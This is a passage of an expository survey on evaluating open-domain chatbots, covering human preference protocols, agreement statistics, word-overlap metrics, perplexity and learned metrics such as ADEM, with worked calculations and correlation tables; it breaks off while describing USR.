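# Human preference judgements and automatic metrics in the evaluation of open-domain chatbots

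## How chatbot answers are judged, and why it is hard

An open-domain chatbot is a computer program that converses with people on any subject, with no fixed task whose completion someone could check. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are current examples. Their developers need to know whether a new version converses better than the last one, and outsiders want to know which chatbot is best. To find out, researchers ask people to choose between outputs or score them, or they compute an automatic metric, which is a score meant to predict those human judgements. Translation and summarisation researchers have used both methods for decades, but conversation is harder to evaluate.

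### One message, many good replies

One message can have many good replies, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who tells an emergency operator, "I would like to report a break-in." The operator might reply "When was this break-in?", "Is anyone hurt or injured?" or "I will send someone right away." All three replies are good, but no two share a word or mean the same thing, so comparing their meanings would work little better than comparing their words.

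When a system performs a task such as booking a table, evaluators can check whether it took the correct actions, as Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*. They can see whether the restaurant has the right reservation, and the system's wording hardly matters. Small talk has no such result to check, so researchers often rely on a reference response, a reply that a person once wrote to the same message. But a good reply can be very different from the reference. In an example from Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, a speaker suggests going to see a film. The person in the recorded conversation declined, while the chatbot accepted and mentioned a film about Turing. The chatbot's reply was reasonable, but it would score zero on BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with the reference.

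One remedy is to collect more references. Gupta and colleagues paid online workers to write four extra replies at each of 6,740 points in a set of everyday dialogues. With a single reference, human replies scored lower on a version of BLEU than replies by three of the four chatbots tested, even though those chatbots were weak. With the extra references, human replies scored well above all four. The benefit levelled off between four and eight references. The number needed probably depends on the message, since "Would you like to dance?" has fewer good replies than "What did you do yesterday?" But nobody can write down every good reply, and in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) conclude that comparison with references becomes less reliable the more open-ended the task is.

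### What a rater sees

Without an answer key, researchers rely on people's judgement and have to decide what to show the judges. In an invented example, a user writes that her sister is moving abroad on Friday and that she doesn't know what to give her. Chatbot A suggests a small framed photograph of the two of them, while chatbot B asks what the sister is like. A few messages later, chatbot A suggests the framed photograph again.

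Raters can judge outputs one at a time or in pairs. In a Likert rating, the rater sees the message and A's suggestion, and gives the suggestion perhaps a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a pairwise preference, the rater sees A's suggestion next to B's question and says which is better. Roller and colleagues note that people are bad at placing things on an absolute scale and rather better at comparing them. The first chatbot a rater meets can also affect the scores of all the later ones, and the pool of raters changes over time, so researchers usually have to rate old systems again alongside a new one. Pairwise judgement reduces some of these problems, but it shows only which chatbot is better, and both may still be bad. It also takes much more work, because ten chatbots make 45 pairs.

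A **per-turn** rater judges each reply separately, so the photograph gets a good mark the first time and a bad one the second. A **per-dialogue** rater gives one verdict at the end. The repetition might then ruin the verdict, or it might hardly count if the last few messages were pleasant, since people tend to give extra weight to what came first and last. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried both methods with pairs of chatbots. Their per-turn question was "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" Per-dialogue raters compared two finished conversations and answered "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" In the per-turn version, the reply the rater picked became the chatbot's actual reply and the chat continued from there, producing a conversation that neither chatbot would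 have had alone. For example, if the rater picks B's question at the start, A may never reach the point where it repeats itself.

Researchers can cut off an existing conversation between two people and have each chatbot supply the next reply. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) lists this method, called static evaluation, as the most popular strategy of its time. It takes few resources, and every chatbot responds to exactly the same message. But the rater sees only one reply from each chatbot, so they can't tell whether it would repeat or contradict itself, or how it would cope with its own earlier mistakes. A live chat shows all of this, but no two live chats are the same.

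After a live chat, either the user or a stranger reading the transcript can rate it. *Online vs Offline* (2024) calls these two approaches first-party and third-party. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) argues for first-party rating because a chatbot is meant to satisfy the person it talks to, and only that person knows whether it did. Third-party rating takes less labour. In practice, the two approaches differ less than their names suggest, because the participant is often playing a role. The *Online vs Offline* data came from workers who role-played an assigned emotion and situation, and the workers in Smith and colleagues' study spoke as a persona described in two sentences.

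Raters can judge conversations between a person and a chatbot, or self-chats, in which one chatbot plays both speakers. In a self-chat, chatbot A would write both the worried message about the sister and the advice. This removes the cost of paying people to converse. ACUTE-Eval, a method in which raters compare two whole conversations, works with transcripts of either kind. Smith and colleagues raise the concern that self-chat has no person to steer the conversation toward topics that are awkward for the chatbot.

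### Automatic scores

All of these protocols take hours of paid work. A team that trains dozens of versions of a chatbot in a month cannot convene raters for each one, so it wants a score that a computer can produce overnight. A fixed formula also gives the same reply the same score every time, whereas a person's score may vary with mood. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, list the advantages of automatic metrics as low cost, speed, consistency and reproducibility, but they judged the metrics of that period far less accurate than people and wanted them to supplement human evaluation.

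The scores fall into three families:

- Word-overlap metrics, such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, measure how many words or word sequences a reply shares with a reference response.
- Learned metrics are models trained to predict the quality score a person would give. Some learn from human ratings. Others learn from a substitute exercise, such as telling the real next reply in a conversation from a random one, and many need no reference response at all.
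- Language-model judges are general language models with a prompt that asks them to score an output or choose between two.

Language-model judges now dominate the evaluation of language models, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). These judges lack some of the repeatability that made automatic scores attractive. In earlier experiments that Norman and colleagues review, judges returned the same verdict more than 95% of the time when the randomness setting was zero, but as little as 70% of the time when it was one.

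Automatic metrics are still evaluated by comparing their scores with human judgements. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a recent competition for new open-domain dialogue metrics, in which the organisers ranked entries by how well their scores correlated with human annotations on up to ten separate qualities.

### Reliability, validity, sensitivity and agreement

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the quality it is supposed to capture. Norman and colleagues give the example of a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first, which is perfectly reliable but not valid because its verdicts don't depend on how good the answers are.

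Human ratings can lack validity too, often because nobody has said what the raters should rate. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an analysis of 478 quality questions from papers on text generation, in which more than half of the questions came without a definition of the quality being rated. The word "fluency" was used for 15 different criteria. In the invented exchange, one rater may prefer B's question because it is friendly, and another may prefer A's photograph because it is an actual answer. If a researcher reports only that "quality" was higher, the result combines two different measurements.

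Sensitivity is how readily a method detects a real difference between two systems. A reliable and valid method can still miss small differences. If most raters give two similar chatbots a 4 each, the scale can't show that one is slightly better. Roller and colleagues report that Likert ratings often fail in this way when the improvement is small.

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same judgement. The raw percentage flatters, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

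κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each pick A and B equally often, chance agreement is 0.5. If they agree on 75% of the pairs, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can be used with more than two raters and with ordered scales. Gupta and colleagues reported a mean kappa of 0.43, which counts as moderate, after removing the workers who agreed least with the others.

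How closely language-model judges appear to agree with people depends a lot on which statistic is reported. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% raw agreement with people had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of this gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, since the raw percentage leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie.

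### Scoring replies and ranking systems

To test a metric, researchers usually compute its correlation with human scores, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the two sets of scores rise and fall together, at 0 one set doesn't help predict the other, and at −1 they move in opposite directions. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only the order of the scores.

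The same metric can correlate very differently with human scores at the response level and at the system level. Response-level correlation measures how closely the metric's scores for single replies match people's scores. System-level correlation uses each chatbot's average scores and measures how closely the metric's ranking of the chatbots matches people's ranking. In an invented example, three chatbots each answer the same four messages. People score the replies from 1 to 5, and a metric scores them from 1 to 10.

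| Message | A: people | A: metric | B: people | B: metric | C: people | C: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 |

The system-level correlation, computed from the averages, is 1. Yet the metric is nearly useless on single replies. For message 1, people liked A's reply best, but the metric scored it lowest. Across all twelve replies, the Pearson correlation is 0.22. Some researchers compute a separate correlation across the systems for each message and average the results, which is the definition in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026). Here that average is 0.04.

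Real metrics show the same split between single replies and whole systems. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested 23 metrics on ten sets of human-rated dialogue. On one set, METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.34 for single replies and 0.94 for whole systems. The system figure is higher because scores are averaged over many replies, which cancels out the metric's errors if they are random. Averaging does not cancel out errors that arise because the metric consistently favours one chatbot's style.

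System-level correlations are also calculated from very few data points. In another of Yeh and colleagues' datasets, every metric, good or bad, had a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because the dataset covered only two chatbots and a straight line always fits two points.

A metric with a high system-level correlation may still be a poor guide for a developer. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) studied question-answering systems and found that ROUGE ranked the systems well but had a correlation of only 0.31 with human judgements of single answers. More than half of the distinct answers were correct but got a low ROUGE score. A developer could therefore fix many wrong answers and see no change in the metric, or raise the metric without improving the answers. Ranking the existing systems well also does not guarantee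 that ROUGE would correctly rank a system later tuned to score well on it.

Using language models as judges has not solved the problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only modestly with the individual votes (a kappa of 0.30), but its ranking of the nine chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the voters' ranking. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a rank correlation of 0.22. A judge with low agreement on single comparisons can therefore produce either an excellent ranking or a very poor one. Some of the disagreement may be due to differences among visitors, since each comparison had only one visitor's vote.

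A metric may rank systems very well partly because of which systems were chosen. Almost any sensible metric will correctly order systems that range from very weak to very strong. But a developer with a slightly improved chatbot has to compare systems that are all good and differ only a little. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which deals with search engines, treats it as an open question whether language-model judges can tell such systems apart.

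## Correlation studies of word-overlap metrics

Chatbot researchers borrowed BLEU and METEOR from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation. BLEU had agreed well with human judges in translation, where the original sentence largely determines the content of the translation. By 2016 researchers were widely using these metrics to compare chatbots, although hardly anyone had checked whether the scores matched human judgements of the replies. Liu and colleagues tested this, and theirs is the study that later papers cite most often when criticising word-overlap metrics.

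### Calculating the scores

Liu and colleagues' exchange about going to see a film can show how BLEU works. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." Suppose a chatbot replies, "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something boring." This reply is incoherent because the speaker gives loving films as the reason for turning one down.

The calculation starts with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Seven of the reply's nine words appear in the reference, as do five of its eight word pairs, so its n-gram precision is 7/9 for single words and 5/8 for pairs. BLEU also clips the count, so a word counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Clipping lowers the single-word precision of the reply "that that that" from 1 to 1/3.

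BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the precisions, which is the nth root of the product of n precisions. BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs, so the incoherent reply gets √(7/9 × 5/8), or about 0.70. BLEU-4, the most common version, adds runs of three words (3 of 7 match) and four words (2 of 6), giving about 0.51. A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a reply that shares no four-word run with the reference has a BLEU-4 of zero however many single words match.

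The last part is the brevity penalty. The reply "Let's do something" has perfect precision, since all its words and pairs occur in the reference, but it leaves out most of the reference. BLEU therefore multiplies the score of a short reply by a number below 1. With c for the length of the chatbot's reply and r for the length of the reference, the whole formula is:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

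BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

For the three-word reply, the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/3), or about 0.14, and the BLEU-2 score is the same. The incoherent reply is as long as the reference, so the penalty doesn't lower its score. The sensible reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

Researchers usually compute BLEU as its designers intended, adding up the matches over a whole test set before dividing by the total number of n-grams in the chatbot's replies. When they score single replies, match counts of zero are so common that they often add a small constant to the counts, which is called smoothing.

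ROUGE-L finds the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both sentences, even if other words come between them. In the example, the list contains seven words, which is 7/9 of both the reply and the reference. ROUGE-L combines the two shares into one score, here 0.78. METEOR matches individual words and also counts shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases, so "film" can match "movie". It gives much more weight to the share of the reference that is matched than to the share of the reply, and it lowers the score when the matching words are scattered.

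Embedding metrics were designed to compare meanings. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Embedding Average averages the lists for all the words in a sentence and compares the result with the average for the reference. Vector Extrema instead keeps the most extreme number in each position, which gives rare and informative words more influence. Greedy Matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence and averages the similarities.

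### The Twitter and Ubuntu experiment

Liu and colleagues compared these metrics with human ratings on two collections of conversations, one from Twitter and one from technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations from each collection and prepared five possible next replies for each conversation, making 100 replies per collection. A person wrote one of the five, a neural network composed another, and two retrieval systems each selected one from a store of human replies. The fifth was a random line from elsewhere in the data.

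Twenty-five volunteers from the researchers' computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. They also split the remaining 23 at random into two groups and correlated the groups' ratings, to see how closely people matched other people. The Spearman correlations were:

| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
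|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding Average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Vector Extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Greedy Matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Twitter, BLEU-2 correlated most strongly with the human ratings, and ROUGE-L's correlation was not statistically significant. On Ubuntu, no metric had a statistically significant correlation. The researchers suspected that good Ubuntu replies depend on specific technical words, which the chatbots rarely produced.

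BLEU-4's correlation of 0.34 with human judgements on Twitter came from scores that were almost all practically zero. Only four replies scored above one billionth. The smoothing constant preserved tiny differences among the rest, and these reflected matches of single words and word pairs, so BLEU-4 behaved like a noisy version of BLEU-2. The researchers recommended BLEU-2 if BLEU had to be used for dialogue.

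Even BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings came partly from punctuation and stopwords, which are very common words that carry little meaning, such as "the" and "of". Removing them lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU-2 also varied with length. Replies within about six words of the reference's length had an average BLEU-2 of 0.074, and the others averaged 0.042, although people rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57.

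The embedding metrics had a different weakness, in that they could give a high score to an inappropriate reply. In one Twitter conversation, a person says they have never felt so sad, and a friend asks why. The reference reply offers to listen to the story, while the chatbot's reply expresses happiness for the sad person. The embedding metrics scored the chatbot's reply highly, probably because "happy" is close to the reference's "welcome" and both replies use the word "I" often. None of these metrics takes the conversation as input, so none can detect that the reply is cruel in context.

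Yet the same metrics showed clear differences between chatbots. On Twitter, a simple keyword-search system scored 0.53 on Embedding Average and a neural retrieval system scored 0.60, with a margin of error of only 0.002. On Ubuntu, one neural network scored 0.13 and another 0.58. A small margin of error shows that the average score would be about the same on another sample of conversations. It doesn't show that the higher-scoring chatbot is better, and on Ubuntu the metric's correlation with human judgements was slightly negative.

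### How much the experiment proves

A hundred replies is a small sample for estimating a correlation. The 95% interval around BLEU-2's 0.36 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.52, and the interval around ROUGE-L's 0.12 runs from −0.07 to 0.31. The order of the metrics in the table is therefore uncertain, and the Ubuntu results are also compatible with a weak positive correlation for most of the metrics. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the sample consists of five replies from each of only 20 conversations, and replies to the same message are not independent.

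The human figure of 0.95 exaggerates how far the metrics fall short. It compares the average of about 11 raters with the average of about 12 others, and averaging removes most of the individual disagreement. If all the raters were about equally consistent, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation of only about 0.62 between two individual raters. A fairer comparison for a metric is one person predicting the group's average, who would reach a correlation of about 0.78. BLEU-2's 0.36 is still far below this, so the main finding holds.

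The choice of replies probably raised the metrics' correlation with human judgements. Liu and colleagues wanted replies that ranged evenly from bad to good, and they included random lines unrelated to the conversation. The correlation could well be lower among replies that are all reasonably good.

The experiment does not show whether BLEU can rank whole chatbots, since the researchers correlated scores only for single replies. It also gave each metric only one reference per conversation. Chatbot developers normally had only one at the time, but BLEU's designers had intended it for several, so adding references was an obvious remedy to try.

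### What more references change

*ΔBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015) scores replies in Twitter conversations against several reference replies weighted by quality. Natural conversations supply only one reply to each message, so the researchers searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for similar messages and borrowed their replies. Many of these fitted badly, so five online workers rated each one, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights from −1 to 1. For example, a borrowed reply about the weather in Russia had a weight of −0.7 in a conversation about beautiful snow. Matching a good reference raises a reply's score, while matching only bad references lowers it.

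The researchers tested the metric on seven systems, five of which were versions of the same translation-style program. They took pairs of systems and asked whether the difference in metric score over 100 replies matched the difference in human ratings. The Spearman correlations were:

| Metric | One reference | Good references only | All references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
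| ΔBLEU | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Ordinary BLEU got slightly worse when the researchers added the poor references, because it gives credit for matching any reference. ΔBLEU improved because it weights each match by the reference's rating. These correlations were calculated from averages over 100 replies, so they are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. Averaging tends to raise correlations, which makes 0.48 a modest result.

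ΔBLEU needs people to rate a set of references for every test message. Developers can reuse the ratings for any number of chatbots, but only on those messages. Yeh and colleagues left ΔBLEU out of their comparison of 23 metrics because it needs several human references for each reply.

Gupta and colleagues paid workers to write four extra references per message and measured correlations on single replies. They collected ratings of 500 replies to 100 messages and scored each reply against the closest reference. In one conversation, a customer in a restaurant asks for the bill, and the chatbot replies that it will grab it and be right back. Raters gave this reply full marks, but its BLEU-2 was 0.03 against the original reference, which asked how everything had been. The score rose to 0.33 with the new references, two of which promised to bring the bill right away.

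Across all 500 replies, the Spearman correlations rose as follows:

| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Vector Extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Every metric Gupta and colleagues tested improved with more references, so the lack of references was part of the problem. But the best correlation with human judgements was still only 0.28, and since the benefit levels off at about eight references, collecting many more would probably not close the gap. Correlations with a single reference also depended heavily on the dataset. BLEU-2 had a correlation of 0.36 on the Twitter replies but only 0.03 on these everyday dialogues.

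Extra references didn't correct every ranking of systems. Even with five references, Vector Extrema and Greedy Matching gave a slightly higher average score to a basic neural chatbot's responses than to human responses.

The additional references were more useful for measuring diversity, or how much a chatbot varies its replies to the same message. The usual measure, Distinct, counts the different words or word sequences in a chatbot's output, so a chatbot can raise its score by producing varied nonsense. Distinct's correlation with human ratings of diversity ranged from −0.13 to 0.02. Gupta and colleagues instead measured how well a chatbot's five replies covered the five references, using BLEU-2 to detect matches. This measure's correlation with the human ratings was 0.21.

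### Task-oriented dialogue

Word-overlap metrics should work better for a system that books restaurants than for an open-domain chatbot. A booking system often decides what to say in one step and puts it into words in another. The second step turns an instruction such as "inform, food = Chinese" into a sentence such as "I am looking for a Chinese restaurant." There are a limited number of ways to phrase this, so the task is similar to translation. An open-domain chatbot also has to choose the content, and most of the variety in good replies comes from that choice.

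Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017), in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, tested this expectation on two sets of restaurant dialogues. For each set, they used 11 people's ratings of five sentences for each of 20 instructions. METEOR's Spearman correlation was 0.30 on one set and 0.35 on the other, and ROUGE-L's correlations were almost the same. Both metrics did better than in the Twitter experiment, but BLEU-2 did not. Its correlation was −0.32 on the set with one reference per instruction and 0.09, which was not significant, on the set with two.

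Two features of the experiment make these numbers hard to interpret. Most sentences got the top rating of 5, so there was little difference in quality for a metric to measure. One of the five sentences for each instruction was the reference itself, which automatically gets a perfect score. If people rated the references highly, those 20 sentences would raise the correlation without showing that the metric can measure the quality of a system's own wording.

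Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, collected ratings of 2,460 sentences from three systems that gave information about restaurants and hotels. No word-based metric correlated above 0.30 with the ratings of single sentences, and many correlated below 0.20. One system produced "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello" where the reference was "the donatello has internet". Raters gave the system's sentence 6 out of 6, but its overlap score was lower than that of a garbled restaurant description they rated 1.

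The metrics' correlations with human ratings were between 0.3 and 0.5 among sentences that people rated as uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 among average and good sentences. Bad sentences made up at most 7% of the total, which helps explain the low overall correlations. Because the metrics did better on bad sentences, Novikova and colleagues thought they could help developers find a system's worst outputs. They also found the metrics fairly reliable for comparing whole systems.

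The narrower choice of content in task-oriented dialogue seems to help METEOR and ROUGE-L a little, but it doesn't make word overlap a good measure of the quality of single sentences.

### Perplexity

Perplexity needs no comparison between a chatbot's reply and a reference, because it measures how well a language model predicts what people actually wrote. The model reads a human conversation one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. If the probabilities of the N actual tokens are q₁ to q_N, then:

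perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is about 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect score is 1.

Developers like perplexity because models are trained directly to reduce it, so measuring it takes almost no extra computation. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't apply to systems that retrieve stored replies. Perplexities also aren't directly comparable between models that divide words into tokens differently.

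Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, reported a far stronger correlation with human judgements for perplexity than anyone had found for word overlap. They built Google's chatbot Meena and asked online workers whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. The specificity question prevents a chatbot from scoring well with safe, empty replies. A test program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, but none of its replies was specific, so its SSA was 35%.

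The researchers trained versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training, and plotted each version's SSA against its perplexity. In free conversations, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93), which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about −0.96. The correlation is negative because versions with lower perplexity tended to have higher SSA. On a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings, perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation.

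All the points on these plots represent versions of one chatbot, which learned from the same data and used the same decoding method (the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into a reply). Adiwardana and colleagues also measured the SSA of four other chatbots but left them out of the correlation. Later authors sometimes overlooked this. For example, *Low-Resource Adaptation of Open-Domain Generative Chatbots* (2021) adopted perplexity as its automatic metric on the grounds that the Meena team had shown the correlation across many leading chatbots.

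In the Meena experiments, changing the decoding method affected reply quality but not perplexity, since the model's probabilities stayed the same. Generating 20 candidate replies and choosing the most probable gave an SSA about ten points higher than using a single random reply. Another decoding change and a rule against repetition later raised the score from 72% to 79% without retraining. The experiments also included beam search, a decoding method that looks for the most probable reply overall. With this method, a version of Meena with the lowest perplexity reached, 10.2, answered "Why do you like the ocean?" mostly with variations on not liking the ocean but loving it.

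*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced the Blender chatbots, gives counterexamples from another family of models. It compares a model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) with one that has 9.4 billion. The larger model had a lower perplexity on the conversations used for the final stage of training, at 8.6 against 9.0. But when raters compared conversations and said which partner they would rather talk to at length, they chose the smaller model 56% of the time, a small margin that could be partly chance. The smaller model also won 75% of its comparisons with Meena, while the larger model won 67%.

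A change in reply length had a much larger effect. When the 2.7-billion-parameter model had to write at least 20 tokens per reply, raters comparing self-chats preferred it to the unrestricted version by 83% to 17%, although both versions used the same underlying model and therefore had the same perplexity. Without the minimum length, a version of the same model only tied with Meena.

Perplexity is therefore useful to a developer who is training versions of one model and keeps the decoding method fixed. It is a poor basis for comparing chatbots from different developers, who make different choices about decoding and reply length. The Meena correlation is also with ratings of how sensible and specific the replies are, and raters choosing which chatbot they would rather talk to may care about other qualities.

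### Overlap scores in recent research

Automatic scores have sometimes decided which chatbots people evaluated. In *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019), a competition with more than 20 entries, the organisers ranked teams by their best placing on any of three measures: perplexity, F1 (word overlap between a reply and the reference), and the ability to pick the real next reply from a list. Only the top seven teams qualified for human evaluation. A chatbot that conversed well but did poorly on all three measures would have been eliminated before this stage.

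Many recent papers on personalised and open-domain dialogue still rely on the overlap scores BLEU, ROUGE and F1 as their main measures of quality, according to *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026). Its examples date from 2023 and 2024, so the evidence about the last two years is indirect. In this kind of research, the chatbot plays a character with a short written profile, and the scores are used to show that a new method's replies are closer to recorded human replies than an older method's.

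Zhang and Traum illustrate the problem with a reference reply in which the speaker says "Yes" and then that they love going to Disney World every year. A reply that changes only "Yes" to "No" contradicts itself but gets a BLEU score of 89 out of 100. A natural reply that means the same as another reference but uses different words gets 3.

Zhang and Traum then re-examined LAPDOG, a 2023 system that retrieves short stories to enrich a character's profile. Its developers used overlap scores both to train it and to show that it beat a simpler system. Zhang and Traum found that the software deleted lines from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker. As a result, the reference was sometimes a reply to a message the chatbot had never seen. Overlap scores could not reveal the fault because they measure only a reply's overlap with the reference.

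After both systems were retrained on the intact conversations, two people and two language models judged replies in 20 dialogues without knowing which system had produced which. The people and the language models agreed closely, and their judgements diverged from the overlap scores. The test was small, and one of the two people was an author of the paper, but the result fits the earlier correlation studies.

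## Tests of learned metrics and language-model judges

From 2017, researchers tried to replace word-overlap metrics such as BLEU with learned metrics, trained at first on human ratings and later on ordinary conversations. Since 2023, many have used language-model judges instead. Scores from these methods often correlate with human ratings better than BLEU does, but researchers have found ways to make each kind of method give wrong scores.

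### ADEM

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) introduced ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model), the first well-known learned metric for chatbots. Online workers scored 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. Each of the 1,026 conversations had four replies: two from retrieval systems, one from a neural network and one from a person. The researchers collected only one rating per reply so that they could include more replies. They trained ADEM on 2,872 of the replies and tested it on 616 from other conversations.

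ADEM takes three inputs: the conversation so far, a reference response and the reply to be scored. A neural network, which the researchers had first trained to continue Twitter conversations, turns each input into a list of 50 numbers. With c for the conversation, r for the reference and r̂ for the reply, the score is:

score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

M and N are matrices of weights that ADEM learns from the human ratings. The first term is large when the reply fits the conversation, and the second when it resembles the reference. The constants α and β scale the result to between 1 and 5. Unlike BLEU, this formula can give a high score to a reply that shares no words with the reference.

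On the test replies, ADEM's Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. ADEM also ranked the four sources of replies almost as people did, with a Pearson correlation of 0.95, but that correlation is based on only four points, one of which represents human writers.

Lowe and colleagues also tested whether ADEM could score replies from a chatbot that was not in its training data. They retrained ADEM with one source of replies left out at a time, then tested it only on replies from that source. The average Spearman correlation was 0.15, and for one of the retrieval systems it was 0.03. Replies from a single source probably vary less in quality, which lowers any correlation. Still, ADEM performed weakly on unseen chatbots, and developers need a metric that works on new ones.

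### Altered and irrelevant replies

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tested the metric on Twitter conversations whose human replies had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. They altered the replies or replaced them, and compared the new scores with the old:

| Reply | Average ADEM score | Share scoring above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | – |
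| Without punctuation | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

ADEM gave nearly every reply a score close to 2.75, good or bad. Repeating the user's words scored 3.03. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM avoided extreme scores, and attributed this to the training method, which penalises large errors heavily and so rewards predictions near the average. Sai and colleagues found another cause in the scoring formula. For a given conversation and reference, the score is a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that represent the reply, minus a constant, so a reply whose numbers lie halfway between those of two others must also score halfway between them. If two good replies score highly, a bad reply whose numbers fall between theirs must score highly too, whatever weights ADEM has learned.

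The researchers then used ADEM's formula to look for high-scoring replies. For a given conversation, they calculated what list of numbers representing a reply would score between 4.6 and 4.9, then searched 470,000 tweets for replies with similar numbers. The best replies found this way had an average ADEM score of 3.62, and searching all the tweets raised the average to 3.93. People rated 250 of the top-scoring replies 1.9 on average. In one conversation, a person mentions getting over a cold, and the high-scoring reply offers an autographed copy of something and includes a link.

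Chatbots rarely write sentences backwards, so some of these tests have little bearing on ordinary use. The result for "fantastic! how are you?" matters more, because chatbots of that period often gave the same bland reply to everything. ADEM also did badly in the comparison by Yeh and colleagues. Its Spearman correlation was −0.06 on one set of conversations and only 0.12 on a set from Twitter, the kind of text it was trained on.

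### Metrics that need no reference

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, avoided both references and training on rated replies. USR stands for "unsupervised and reference-free", and it uses three models that learn from ordinary human conversations:

- The fluency model is a language model trained to predict hidden words. A reply scores well if its words are easy to predict from the words around them.
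- The relevance model learns to tell the real next reply in a conversation from a random one.
- The knowledge model estimates whether the reply uses a fact that the chatbot had received.

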